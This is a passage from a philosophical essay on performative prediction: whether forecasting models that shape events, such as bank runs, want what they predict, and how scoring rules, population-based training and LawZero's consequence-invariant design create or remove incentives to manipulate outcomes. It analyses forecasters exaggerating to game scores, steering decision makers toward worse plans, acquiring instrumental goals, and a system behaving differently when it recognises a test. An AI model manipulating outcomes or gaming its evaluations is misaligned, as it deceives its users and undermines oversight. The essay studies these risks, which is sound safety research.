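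The audience's response also determines whether a forecast makes an event more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and a high forecast prompts extra care that may prevent the readmission. The other predicts which patients will die, and a high forecast may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. The audience can also be a program. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe video platforms that prominently display whatever a model predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it without ever seeing the forecast.

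The model matters too, because a model that returned 0.04 every morning would never alarm anyone. But even with a complete description of the bank model, we couldn't tell whether Thursday's 0.7 made a run more likely. If depositors and the central bank see the number at the same time, the result may depend on whether an emergency loan arrives before depositors line up to withdraw their money.

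## Does a model that makes its forecast come true want what it forecasts?

Suppose Thursday's 0.7 is something the bank model does, and depositors see it before the central bank can lend the bank money, so a run becomes more likely. The argument that the model wants the run then needs only its third premise, that the output raises the chance of a run through the right kind of disposition. Which kind is right depends on the version of the action-based theory.

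### Tics and side effects

The model passes the simple version of the test. When deposits fall, it returns a high number, and with these readers a high number makes a run more likely. It is therefore disposed to act in a way that brings about runs.

The simple version also attributes desires in far too many other cases. It implies that the woman with a stutter wants to stutter, even if she dreads speaking in public and pays a therapist to help her stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cases like hers as a common reason for preferring a more demanding version.

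On the simple version, the bank model would also want many things besides the run. Computing the 0.7 warms the room slightly, so the model would want a warmer room. If the supervisor always puts off lunch when the number is high, the model would want her to eat late. The simple version can't separate the run from these side effects, because it depends only on what the behaviour tends to produce.

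The simple version doesn't even support the claim that models want what they predict. The forecast that hospitals would run out of beds made a shortage less likely, so on this version a model that issued it would want the hospitals to have enough beds, the opposite of what it forecast. In the reversal test, just moving a cable changed the flood model's supposed desire in the same way.

A defender could emphasize the words "so as to". In ordinary English, someone who acts so as to bring about p is aiming at p. This reading excludes the stutterer, who isn't aiming at anything, along with the warm room and the late lunch. But it needs an account of aiming, and the belief-guided and function versions are the natural places to look for one.

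### The nervous tennis player

The belief-guided version also has an awkward case, which Dennis Stampe described in 1986. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, which means missing two serves in a row and losing the point. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way and double faults. He has become disposed to do something he believes will cause a double fault, though he doesn't want one.

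He is the closest human parallel to a model whose forecast makes itself true. His expectation of an event brings the event about through his own nerves, whereas the bank model's forecast takes effect by making depositors nervous.

Athletes do seem to fail in this way. In *Don't miss, don't miss, d'oh!*, Woodman, Barlow and Gorgulu (2015) tested the theory of ironic processes, which says that trying not to make an error can cause it when the mind is under strain. They report that anxious performers do worse specifically where they least want to. If so, an anxious player's tendency to double fault may be a sign of how much he wants to avoid it.

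The player comes closer to satisfying the belief-guided version than the bank model does, because he at least has a belief about what his serve will cause, while the model has no information about what its numbers cause. If he doesn't want the double fault, there is even less reason to think the model wants the bank run.

A defender of the belief-guided version can reply to Stampe that wanting p means being disposed to do *whatever* one believes is likely to bring about p. The player is disposed to double fault in only one way. He knows that hitting both balls over the fence would guarantee a double fault, but he has no tendency to do that.

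In philosophy, a deviant causal chain occurs when a mental state leads to the fitting result in the wrong way. *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) cites philosophers who think that deviance in desires is a special case of deviance in dispositions. David Lewis discussed an example of the general problem, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive noise when someone strikes it, and a man who hates the noise comes and tears the dish apart. The dish ends up broken whenever someone strikes it within his hearing, but it isn't fragile.

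The bank model's number leads to a run only through other people's reactions, but that isn't enough to make the model like the dish. A speculator who publishes a frightening number also relies on other people's reactions, and he wants the run. The difference is that he chooses the number because of the panic it will cause. If high numbers stopped causing panic, he would try something else.

### Two audiences

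We can test for this difference by giving a forecaster two audiences that react in opposite ways. Let x be the announced probability of a run. Depositors at one bank trust the forecaster, and after her announcement the chance of a run there is

0.2 + 0.6x.

Depositors at another bank are contrarians. They take a high forecast as a sign that the authorities are on guard and a low one as a sign of a cover-up, so the chance of a run there is

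0.8 − 0.6x.

An honest forecaster wants her number to match the chance of a run that results from announcing it. For the trusting depositors she solves x = 0.2 + 0.6x, and for the contrarians x = 0.8 − 0.6x. The fixed point is 0.5 at both banks. A forecaster who wants a run announces 1 to the trusting depositors and 0 to the contrarians, which makes the chance of a run 0.8 at both banks.

| Forecaster | Says to trusting depositors | Resulting chance of a run | Says to contrarians | Resulting chance of a run |
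|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wants a run | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wants to prevent a run | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Overstates the risk to everyone | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The alarmist in the last row forecasts 0.8 at both banks. At the trusting bank, this makes a run more likely than an honest forecast would, so someone who watched only that bank might suspect her of wanting a run. At the contrarian bank, the same forecast makes a run less likely, which counts against that suspicion.

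Different forecasts for the two groups don't by themselves show that the forecaster wants a run, because an honest forecaster's could differ too. If the trusting depositors were more anxious, so that a forecast of x gave their bank a 0.3 + 0.6x chance of a run, an honest forecaster would tell them 0.75 and still tell the contrarians 0.5. A forecaster shows that it wants a run by giving up accuracy to make one more likely, exaggerating or understating the chance depending on which works.

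A weak desire would be harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster cares mostly about accuracy and slightly about having a run, so she picks the x that maximises

0.1c − (x − c)²,

where c is the chance of a run that results from announcing x. Her best forecast is about 0.69 for the trusting depositors but about 0.49 for the contrarians. She barely moves from 0.5 with the contrarians because the forecast and the resulting chance move in opposite directions there, so the error grows quickly. If her forecasts also varied with each bank's figures, an investigator could easily miss a difference of 0.01.

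The bank model can't tell the two audiences apart, so it returns the same number to both when given the same figures. On the belief-guided version, then, it doesn't want a run to happen or to be prevented. The developers could add data on how each bank's depositors had responded to past forecasts. But if they simply kept retraining the model to match what happened, its forecasts would move towards 0.5 at both banks, as the honest forecaster's do.

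Some philosophers would doubt that a forecaster must want a run, even if she adapted to her audience in this way. In their *Introduction* (2017), Lauria and Deonna describe Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he comes across. He doesn't enjoy doing it, isn't hoping to hear music, and sees nothing good in it. Quinn thinks the man doesn't want to turn on radios. Pineda-Oliva defends the action-based theory against this objection. If Quinn is right, we would also need to know whether the forecaster sees anything good in a run, and we can't learn that from her numbers.

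### What the output was selected for

The function version easily handles the case of the nervous tennis player. The belief that one is about to double fault can cause a double fault, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that is not the belief's function. It is a side effect, like the thumping noise a heart makes.

Training can only have favoured the bank model's inner states for matching bank runs, not for producing them, because the model's outputs could not affect the runs on record.

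What people count as a malfunction supports the same conclusion. If runs followed three in ten forecasts of 0.04, the developers would say that the model was faulty and try to fix it, but nobody would think it needed fixing if its high forecasts stopped alarming depositors.

Users' choices among models can complicate matters. Suppose the central bank tries several models and keeps the one whose warnings help it prevent the most runs. Someone could argue that this model has acquired the function of preventing runs, just as barometers may have acquired the function of keeping boats in harbour. On the function version, it might then want the opposite of what it predicts. A speculator who profits from runs might keep a different model because its warnings help cause them. In both cases, the effects of the forecasts help determine which model the user keeps, which doesn't happen when developers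 train a model on old records.

### Wanting both outcomes

Even if the model had desires, it would be hard to say what it wanted. If assigning a probability to an outcome were a way of wanting it, a model that gave a run a probability of 0.6 and no run 0.4 would want both, and a language model would want every word in its vocabulary to come next, some only slightly.

Wanting incompatible things is not absurd in itself. In *Desires and Dispositions*, Ashwell (2009) argues that an object can have conflicting dispositions, and that having conflicting desires involves having such dispositions. In her example, someone wants coffee because she loves the taste but also wants to skip it so she can sleep.

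This answers the charge of incoherence, but the bank model isn't much like the coffee drinker. Her two desires have different sources, and each can change without the other. If someone offers her decaffeinated coffee, she loses her reason to refuse but still wants the taste. The model's 0.6 and 0.4 are the same estimate expressed in two ways. If its supposed desire for a run grew stronger, its supposed desire for no run would weaken by the same amount.

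If the model wants only the most likely outcome, then what it wants depends on how its developers divide up the possibilities. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to no run, 0.35 to a small run and 0.25 to a large run. No run is the most likely of these three outcomes, so the model would want no run. But if the developers had combined the small and large runs into one outcome, a run would be more likely, at 0.6, and the same forecast would make the model want a run.

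If the model wanted whatever it forecast, new data could also reverse what it wanted. The model would switch from wanting the bank to survive to wanting it to fail if its estimate of the chance of a run rose from 0.49 to 0.51, even though it had learned nothing that made failure more attractive.

The model's supposed desire for a run is also strongest when a run is almost certain. This is strange, because that is when someone who wanted a run would have the least left to do. Pineda-Oliva defends a related principle, the "death of desire", which says that people ordinarily stop wanting something once they believe they have it. The principle doesn't strictly apply to forecasts, because it concerns what is already the case.

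### Does the model want to be accurate?

A desire for accuracy would avoid these problems. It would stay the same from Monday to Thursday and from one bank to the next, and it would explain every number the model returns.

Grant and Phillips-Brown's principle that someone with a desire is disposed to do what she believes will satisfy it suggests how to test for a desire. A human forecaster who wants to be accurate will telephone the bank if a deposit figure is missing, check a suspicious share price, and wait for the evening figures if she has time. The bank model does none of this and returns a number from whatever figures it receives.

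A desire for accuracy could also lead a forecaster to want the event she predicts. Suppose she has announced a 90% chance of a bank run and cares only about how close her number comes to the outcome. Starting a rumour that the bank is failing would then help her as much as gathering better data would. A belief should change to fit the world, so a forecaster who starts a rumour to make her forecast come true is treating the forecast as a goal.

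Most forecasters who want to be accurate don't want it in this way, and an example from Grant and Phillips-Brown helps explain why. The only milk in Millie's refrigerator is spoiled, and she isn't disposed to drink it. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that she still wants to drink milk, but that her desire is "ways-specific", meaning that only certain ways of drinking milk would satisfy it. Similarly, a forecaster might want to be accurate by making her forecast fit the evidence, and get no satisfaction from a run she caused.

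A defender of the bank model could extend this idea by saying that the model wants accuracy only if it comes from applying its own formula to the figures it receives. Its failure to look for better figures would then be no evidence against the desire. But the same defence would work for the stutterer, who might want to stutter only in the way she already does. Millie is particular about the milk, but she would happily take a fresh carton from either a shop or a neighbour. If a supposed desire allows only what a system already does, it adds nothing to a description of the system's behaviour.

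Developers could look for better evidence by letting the model respond to a missing deposit figure in two ways. It could return a probability immediately or return a code that makes the scaffold fetch the figure. If a system wanted to be accurate and had information about what the code did, it would use the code when the missing figure mattered and skip it when the answer was already clear. The bank model has no such tendency, because its training involved only probabilities. A system that reliably used the code this way, and also found other ways to improve its forecasts, could reasonably be said to want accuracy on the belief-guided version.

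The kind of accuracy the system wanted would still matter. If it wanted its forecast to match the resulting chance, it would tell the trusting depositors 0.5. A score maximiser graded on squared error would do better by telling them 0 or 1. Both would score equally well, so it would have a reason to make the outcome predictable but no reason to prefer a run.

The function version seems more favourable to a desire for accuracy, because training selected the bank model's inner states for producing numbers that match. But matching the world is also the job of a belief. The lens of an eye has the job of producing sharp images, and nobody thinks it wants them. If contributing to accuracy were enough for wanting it, the function version would no longer distinguish having a belief from wanting one's beliefs to be true. A desire for accuracy would more plausibly be a separate state with the job of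 getting the system to improve its forecasts, for example by fetching missing figures. The bank model had nothing like that to do when it was trained on old records.

### Hidden desires

The best argument that the model has desires is that something might be masking them, as foam packed around a wine glass masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking. Pineda-Oliva points out that a person still has desires when she is asleep or when a stronger desire overrides them. Perhaps the bank model also wants a run but never shows it, because training makes every output follow the past frequencies.

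We know the packed glass is fragile because similar glasses have broken, and we know what the sleeper wants because of what she did when she was awake. But the bank model's desire would never show in any copy of the model.

Maria Alvarez would reject such a desire. In a passage from her 2017 chapter, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's blog post *Desires 2008* (2018), she claims that someone has a desire only if it has already shown itself in some way, though not necessarily in action. A glass, by contrast, can be fragile without ever having cracked. Alvarez's *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action* also examines a way desires seem to differ from the dispositions of inanimate things. Other philosophers are more willing to use the general theory of dispositions to defend the action-based theory. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions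 behind objections to it.

Even if Alvarez is wrong and a desire can stay hidden forever, this gives us no reason to think the bank model wants a run. It could just as well have a hidden desire for the bank to survive, or for something unrelated to the bank.

A defender might say instead that the model wants a run to happen regardless of what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of someone who wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Such cases are a problem for the action-based theory because action seems ill-suited to satisfying the desire, and some of the theory's supporters call these attitudes wishes. These cases don't help the argument about the model, because that argument uses the action-based theory to infer the model's desires from its outputs.

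Researchers might find better evidence inside a model. Representationalists hold that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent things and have the right causal roles. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models are easier to assess on this view than on interpretationism, because researchers have complete access to their internal workings. They describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate program that used the model's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7 per cent.

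A similar probe might show that a forecasting model tracks who reads its forecasts. On the belief-guided version, the model would need this information to want a run, but having it wouldn't amount to a desire. The Othello model tracks the positions of both colours, and this doesn't suggest that it wants either to win. An internal state that raised run forecasts when the readers were trusting depositors and lowered them when the readers were contrarians would be evidence of a desire for runs. Researchers could check the state's causal role by altering it and seeing whether this pattern changed.

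### One number and the best explanation

Even a single number can be a means of acting, so the bank model's narrow output isn't the reason to doubt that it wants what it forecasts. A paralysed patient who can only blink can still show that she wants water, if she switches to two blinks when her nurse says that two blinks now mean water and one means music.

Wanting may also come in degrees. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* recommends thinking of an attitude as a "posture of the mind" that can match a typical posture more or less closely. On this view, the bank model might want a run to a slight degree because, like the speculator, it returns numbers that make trusting depositors panic. But the match is very slight, since it covers only one effect on one kind of audience. The alarmist in the table matches the speculator just as well at the trusting bank, but she makes runs less likely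 at the contrarian one.

Interpretationism helps the defender most, because it requires only that the desire be part of the best explanation of the system's behaviour. Suppose a system gives the trusting depositors a forecast of 0.97 and the contrarians 0.04, then swaps the two numbers when newspapers report that each group has changed its attitude. The hypothesis that it reports the odds predicts 0.5 in every case, so it can't explain the swap. The hypothesis that it wants runs explains all four numbers. An interpretationist should conclude that the system wants runs, however simple its internal workings are, and a supporter of the belief-guided version would have good reason to agree.

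Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known interpretationists, might not have accepted this at the end of his career. According to the talk abstract *Desire homuncularism*, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds must have parts with their own simpler forms of caring and agency. On that view, we would also have to find out whether any part of the system cared about anything.

The bank model doesn't get as far as this dispute, because it says the same thing to both audiences.

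## Can training give a predictor a stake in what happens?

The bank model gives trusting and contrarian depositors the same forecast because its training never involved the effects of its forecasts. Its developers could instead have shown the forecasts to depositors, waited to see which banks had runs, and adjusted the model to improve its score. The forecasts would then have affected the events that determined the score, and the model might have come to favour some outcomes over others. Which outcomes it favoured would depend on what the score rewarded.

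### Accuracy and predictability

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by announcing something other than what she believes. It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and so is the quadratic score, which gives a forecast an expected score of

2p·q − |p|².

Here p lists the probabilities the forecaster announces and q lists the true probabilities. To get p·q, we multiply the matching entries and add the results, and to get |p|² we add the squares of the entries in p. If a run has a true chance of 0.7 and the forecaster announces 0.7, her expected score is 2(0.49 + 0.09) − 0.58 = 0.58. If she announces 0.9, it falls to 0.50.

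With only two outcomes, let x be the announced probability of a run and c its actual chance. The formula then becomes

1 − 2c(1 − c) − 2(x − c)².

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy, and it is zero when x = c. The middle term is a penalty for unpredictability, which is largest when a run is as likely as not and zero when a run is certain or impossible. If the forecast has no effect on c, the forecaster can improve her score only by being accurate, but if it does, she can also improve her score by making the outcome easier to predict.

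At the bank with trusting depositors, where a forecast of x makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6x, the honest forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5. A forecast of 1 raises the chance to 0.8 and scores 1 − 0.32 − 0.08 = 0.6, and a forecast of 0 also scores 0.6. The score for any forecast x is 0.5 + 0.4(x − 0.5)², so the honest forecast scores lowest. With the contrarians, the score is 0.5 − 4.4(x − 0.5)², so the honest forecast scores highest.

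A score maximiser would therefore give the trusting depositors a forecast of 0 or 1 and the contrarians a forecast of 0.5. A forecaster who wanted a run would give the contrarians a forecast of 0, so the score maximiser doesn't behave like someone who wants a run, even though it might cause one.

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the newspaper's readers respond less evenly. The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.82. The best low forecast is about 0.03, which scores about 0.844. A forecast of 1 makes the chance of a run 0.946 and scores 0.892, the highest of any forecast. A score maximiser would therefore announce that a run was certain, and a run would very probably follow.

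The score maximiser would want the bank run only as a means to a high score, as a patient wants a filling only to keep the tooth. Suppose the government guarantees deposits, and this calms readers enough that a forecast of 0.02 leaves the chance of a run at 0.02. That forecast would score about 0.961, so the score maximiser would print it, and the run would probably not happen. A speculator who had bet against the bank, however, would keep looking for a way to start a run.

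### How far a score maximiser exaggerates

Exaggeration also improved the score for the coin whose chance of heads was 0.6 plus 0.2 times the forecast. Raising the accurate forecast of 0.75 to 0.76 adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty for inaccuracy but cuts the penalty for unpredictability by about 0.002. Near a fixed point, a small exaggeration raises the first penalty in proportion to the square of its size and lowers the second in proportion to its size. A small enough exaggeration therefore improves the score, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the outcome has exactly a 50% chance.

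Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are audiences for which the only fixed point doesn't get the best score. They also show that if people's responses are smooth and vary randomly in a suitable way, there is no chance that a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 will both be accurate and get the best score.

The error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, their bound implies that the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most half the maximum rate at which that probability changes with the forecast. If changing the forecast by ten percentage points never changes the chance of a run by more than one point, the error can't exceed five points.

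In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random responses and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and the median was about 0.08. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10 per cent are common in this setting. The responses were artificial, so we can't infer from them how much a published economic forecast would exaggerate.

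A different scoring rule can help only partly. With two outcomes, a proper rule can keep the error as small as we like, but the stakes then vary enormously between probabilities, so the model might be careful near 2/3 and careless near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. And if several forecasts would be accurate, even a rule that produced nearly accurate forecasts would favour one over another.

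### Grading a model and giving it a goal

A score maximiser picks the best-scoring forecast by definition. A trained model need not do this, even if the training program uses the score to adjust it. The adjustments depend on what the program treats as fixed. Suppose a model currently tells the trusting depositors 0.6, which makes the chance of a run 0.56. Ordinary training compares the forecast with the runs that followed and treats their frequency as given. The slope of the score is then

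4(c − x) = 4(0.56 − 0.60) = −0.16,

so the program lowers the forecast. A program that also counted the forecast's effect on the chance of a run would add

0.6(4x − 2) = 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24.

The total is +0.08, so this program would raise the forecast. With the same readers and scoring rule, ordinary training leads to an honest forecast of 0.5, while the other kind leads to a forecast of 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues find that several methods lead to fixed points, or close to them, including repeated retraining, gradual adjustment of the parameters, and prediction markets in which no single trader has much weight. They do so for the same reason that ordinary training does here, which is that each method improves the forecast while treating the resulting probability as given. A model trained this way may end up at a forecast that causes runs, but the training doesn't favour that forecast for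 causing them.

A model could still learn to exploit its influence without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. The model might develop an internal search that compares possible forecasts by their expected scores. It might learn from old records and then behave differently once it has information about its own influence. Developers might also train the model by some method other than gradual adjustment, or choose between whole models based on how well they perform after release.

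The danger of selecting among whole models is easy to miss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied hidden incentives for what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a model's data that the model itself causes. Population-based training can create such incentives. In this method, developers run many copies of a model, discard the worst performers and replace them with altered versions of the best.

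Suppose developers give two copies of a forecaster to separate groups of trusting depositors. One copy announces 0.5, and the other, because of an accident in training, announces 0.9. The exaggerating copy scores 0.564 and the honest one 0.5, so the developers keep the exaggerating copy and make new versions of it. After enough rounds, the forecasts will be close to 1, even though no copy calculated the effect of a forecast and no developer wanted a bank run.

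On the function version of the action-based theory, it is hard to deny that these models have a stake in what happens, since the states that produce high forecasts survived because of those forecasts' effect on the world. The function of these states is less clear. It could be to cause runs or to make outcomes predictable, since in this population they always made outcomes predictable by causing runs. If the first accident had produced a forecast of 0.1, the same process would have led to models that prevent runs.

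### Changing the rewards

If a proper scoring rule rewards influence, developers might pay forecasters differently. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) suggests paying a forecaster a fixed amount and fining her if an audit shows that she misreported the odds. The fixed payment gives her no reason to make the outcome predictable, so her only incentive is to avoid the fine.

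Adding an audit to an ordinary scoring rule works less well. Without a fine, the best forecast for the coin is about 0.83, while the honest forecast is 0.75. If x is the announced chance of heads, then by Chan's formula an expected fine of (x − 0.75)² lowers the best forecast to about 0.78. Larger fines bring it closer to 0.75, but no finite fine removes the exaggeration entirely.

Audits make sense for a financial institution because a court can demand its documents. Chan says it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The proposal also assumes that auditors are more likely to detect an inaccurate forecast the further it is from the true probability, so they would need an independent way to determine that probability.

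Hudson starts with cases where someone uses forecasts to choose between plans. Suppose a central bank can either lend a failing bank money, which works half the time, or arrange a merger, which works a quarter of the time. It asks a forecaster about each plan and chooses the one she rates more likely to work. With the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster has an expected score of ln 0.5, about −0.69. If she falsely gives the loan a 0.2 chance of working, the central bank arranges the merger, and her honest forecast for the merger has an expected score of about −0.56. She scores higher by steering the central bank to the worse plan because its result is easier to predict. Hudson's probabilities come from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who showed that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster.

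Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and give each one her own score minus the other's. If one says 0.2 for the loan and the other says 0.5, the central bank follows the more optimistic forecast and makes the loan. The honest forecaster then expects to outscore the other by about 0.22. Neither can gain by making the result more predictable, because that would raise both scores equally and leave the difference unchanged.

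Hudson tested this in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker used the models' forecasts to choose actions, and Hudson designed the training to account for each forecast's effect on that choice. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker stopped getting better results. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving.

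The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiment is far simpler than a banking system. But the experiment shows that training with only a standard score can produce manipulative forecasts if the training program takes the forecasts' effects into account. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the required incentive for honesty, and concludes that such an incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

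Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a design in which a machine sometimes hides the forecast from everyone and scores the forecaster only then. Since a hidden forecast can't influence anything, even a forecaster trying to maximise its score would have no reason to exaggerate.

The forecaster's answer might not be the one readers need. The chance of a bank run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing, so the forecaster would answer 0.3, but printing that number lowers the chance to about 0.25. In the epidemic example, the forecaster would answer 0.9, which is far from what would happen after the announcement, but officials could use it to judge how badly they need to act. The design also requires enough hidden forecasts to learn from, which is a serious limitation for rare events like bank runs.

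### Training without consequences

LawZero's proposal aims to keep preferences from developing. Fornasiere and colleagues define consequence invariance by imagining someone who prefers some effects of the model's forecasts to others. Training is consequence-invariant if it would have gone exactly the same way whatever that person preferred. This rules out rewarding a model for the effects of its forecasts or choosing between saved versions of it by how well they did after release.

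Bengio and colleagues would train their predictor on a fixed set of records. If its forecasts later affected the world, developers could use the results to train a new predictor, but not the current one. The researchers would also label most statements in the records by source, so "the bank is failing" would become "a newspaper wrote that the bank is failing". The predictor would then have to explain why people say things, which the researchers hope will keep it from imitating the writers' goals.

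A simple example from Bengio and colleagues shows why accuracy isn't enough. A marker moves one step left or right each minute, and its chance of moving right equals the announced forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so no scoring rule could penalize a predictor for inaccuracy, whichever one it chose. The predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of position 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right, and the marker would drift to 5 and stay nearby.

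Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance precisely by using symmetries between possible futures. Here, the symmetry swaps left and right throughout the future. A predictor that respects it must lean as strongly to the left at −3 as to the right at 3, so it can't push the marker towards 5 from every position. It could still push the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that outsiders would find it hard to check the property from a model's behaviour. They require the property of the training process rather than of every predictor it produces along the way.

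Fornasiere and colleagues still want the predictor to understand its own influence, since a forecaster who ignored it would often be wrong. They would therefore ask, "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q", for many values of q. In the case of the trusting depositors, the correct answer is 0.8 if q is 1 and 0.5 if q is 0.5. The question supplies the output, so the predictor has nothing to gain by choosing a different one. The scaffold can then look for a q equal to the answer, which here is 0.5.

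Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. If the central bank has only ever announced forecasts near 0.5, its records don't show what depositors do when they hear a forecast of 1. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the records, but it isn't clear how well a predictor could generalise from these to a real panic.

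A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, raises a broader version of this worry, arguing that correlations alone can't reveal what causes what, so a system that never acts can't fully understand the world. A commenter replies that a system could learn a lot by assuming that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The objection also seems too strong because the records a system learns from can include other people's experiments. But those experiments are unlikely to cover the effects of a new predictor's own announcements, so the objection has some force on the question LawZero most needs to answer.

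When several forecasts would each be accurate, someone also has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the scaffold, which could use openly stated criteria such as avoiding harm. In the newspaper example, it would choose 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the alternative of ignoring consequences and choosing the least definite forecast. That would apparently be 0.6, since it is closest to even odds, and it would make a run six times as likely as 0.1 would. I think the openly stated preference is better here, because the choice affects what happens even when it is made without considering the consequences.

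### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Training that never rewards a predictor for its effects could still produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with their safety checks in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. They then compare predictors that fit the training target equally well and prove that

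chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit when training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous at every level of fit and training multiplies the share by at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

The proof is short, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues point out that serious harm often requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks the safety of a mental-health chatbot's replies. The predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies for the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 risky replies each. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the chance of making all of them would be 10 to the power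 of −20,000.

The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. A predictor that underestimated how flattery affects lonely people might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and say their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also recognise that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the harmful mistakes tended to occur alongside features that many predictors share.

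R is also hard to measure where it matters most. Randomly initialised models hardly ever predict well, so sampling them tells us very little about what share of accurate predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors at each level of fit. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The argument for C relies on consequence invariance. Training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through an accidental connection with features that it does favour. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't yet establish it for any particular harm. It also assumes that nobody chose the records to produce a harmful result, and it doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* adds that a predictor asked how to cure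 cancer might describe a plan that involves building a dangerous agent. That would be a reason to be cautious about using its answers, but not evidence that it wanted anything.

### Would prediction alone lead to steering?

Some critics think that training for accurate prediction would eventually produce a system that steers the world, whatever precautions its developers took. A very capable predictor might search internally through possible forecasts, and would need a standard for comparing them. If that standard were a good score, the system would have a reason to make the world more predictable. Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell have argued that almost any lasting goal also gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and Bengio and colleagues take seriously the worry that a goal of accurate prediction would do the same. Hudson mentions an extreme version of the worry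 from Hubinger and colleagues (2023), that a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one.

The weak step is inferring that a system trained to predict well has the goal of getting good scores. When a system is trained on past events, an honest forecaster and a score maximiser would give the same forecasts, because neither can change what happened. Training therefore can't favour one over the other based on their scores. The two would differ only after release, when their forecasts could affect what happens.

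Training on old records gives no advantage to a system that would steer, so the critics can't say that it rewards steering. LawZero also can't cite good results on those records as evidence that a predictor won't steer, because a score maximiser would have achieved the same results. A score maximiser needs extra machinery to work out how forecasts affect scores. This machinery is useless on old records, which is some reason to expect simpler predictors. But a system that learned to predict people and markets very well might already have most of that machinery.

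Hudson's second experiment provides a little evidence against the critics. It began with models that had already learned to influence the decision maker. They manipulated less when training stopped counting the effects of their forecasts, which Hudson compares to training on historical data. The manipulation decreased faster when two different forecasts from the same model competed. But these small models had learned to influence choices as a habit, and the critics are worried about systems that decide to do so by reasoning.

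A more direct test would be to give a capable predictor reliable information about both kinds of depositors, without training it on the effects of its forecasts. If it gave both groups a forecast of 0.5, that would support LawZero. If it gave the trusting depositors 1 and the contrarians 0.5, it would be behaving like a score maximiser, and the critics would have a strong case. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a system that could recognise a test might behave differently in real use.

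### What reward does to a language model

Chatbot developers train language models for more than prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and the training program adjusts the model to produce responses that people are likely to prefer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examines how this training affects the model's ability to predict.

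Researchers compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two language models trained to predict the next word, with chatbots that developers had made from them. They tested how well each model predicted the next word in nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, news stories and conversations with assistants. The chatbots were consistently worse at this, even on the conversations, which resemble the text they were supposed to produce. Further training on each kind of text didn't close the gap. These models are much less capable than those of 2026, so the gap may be a different size now.

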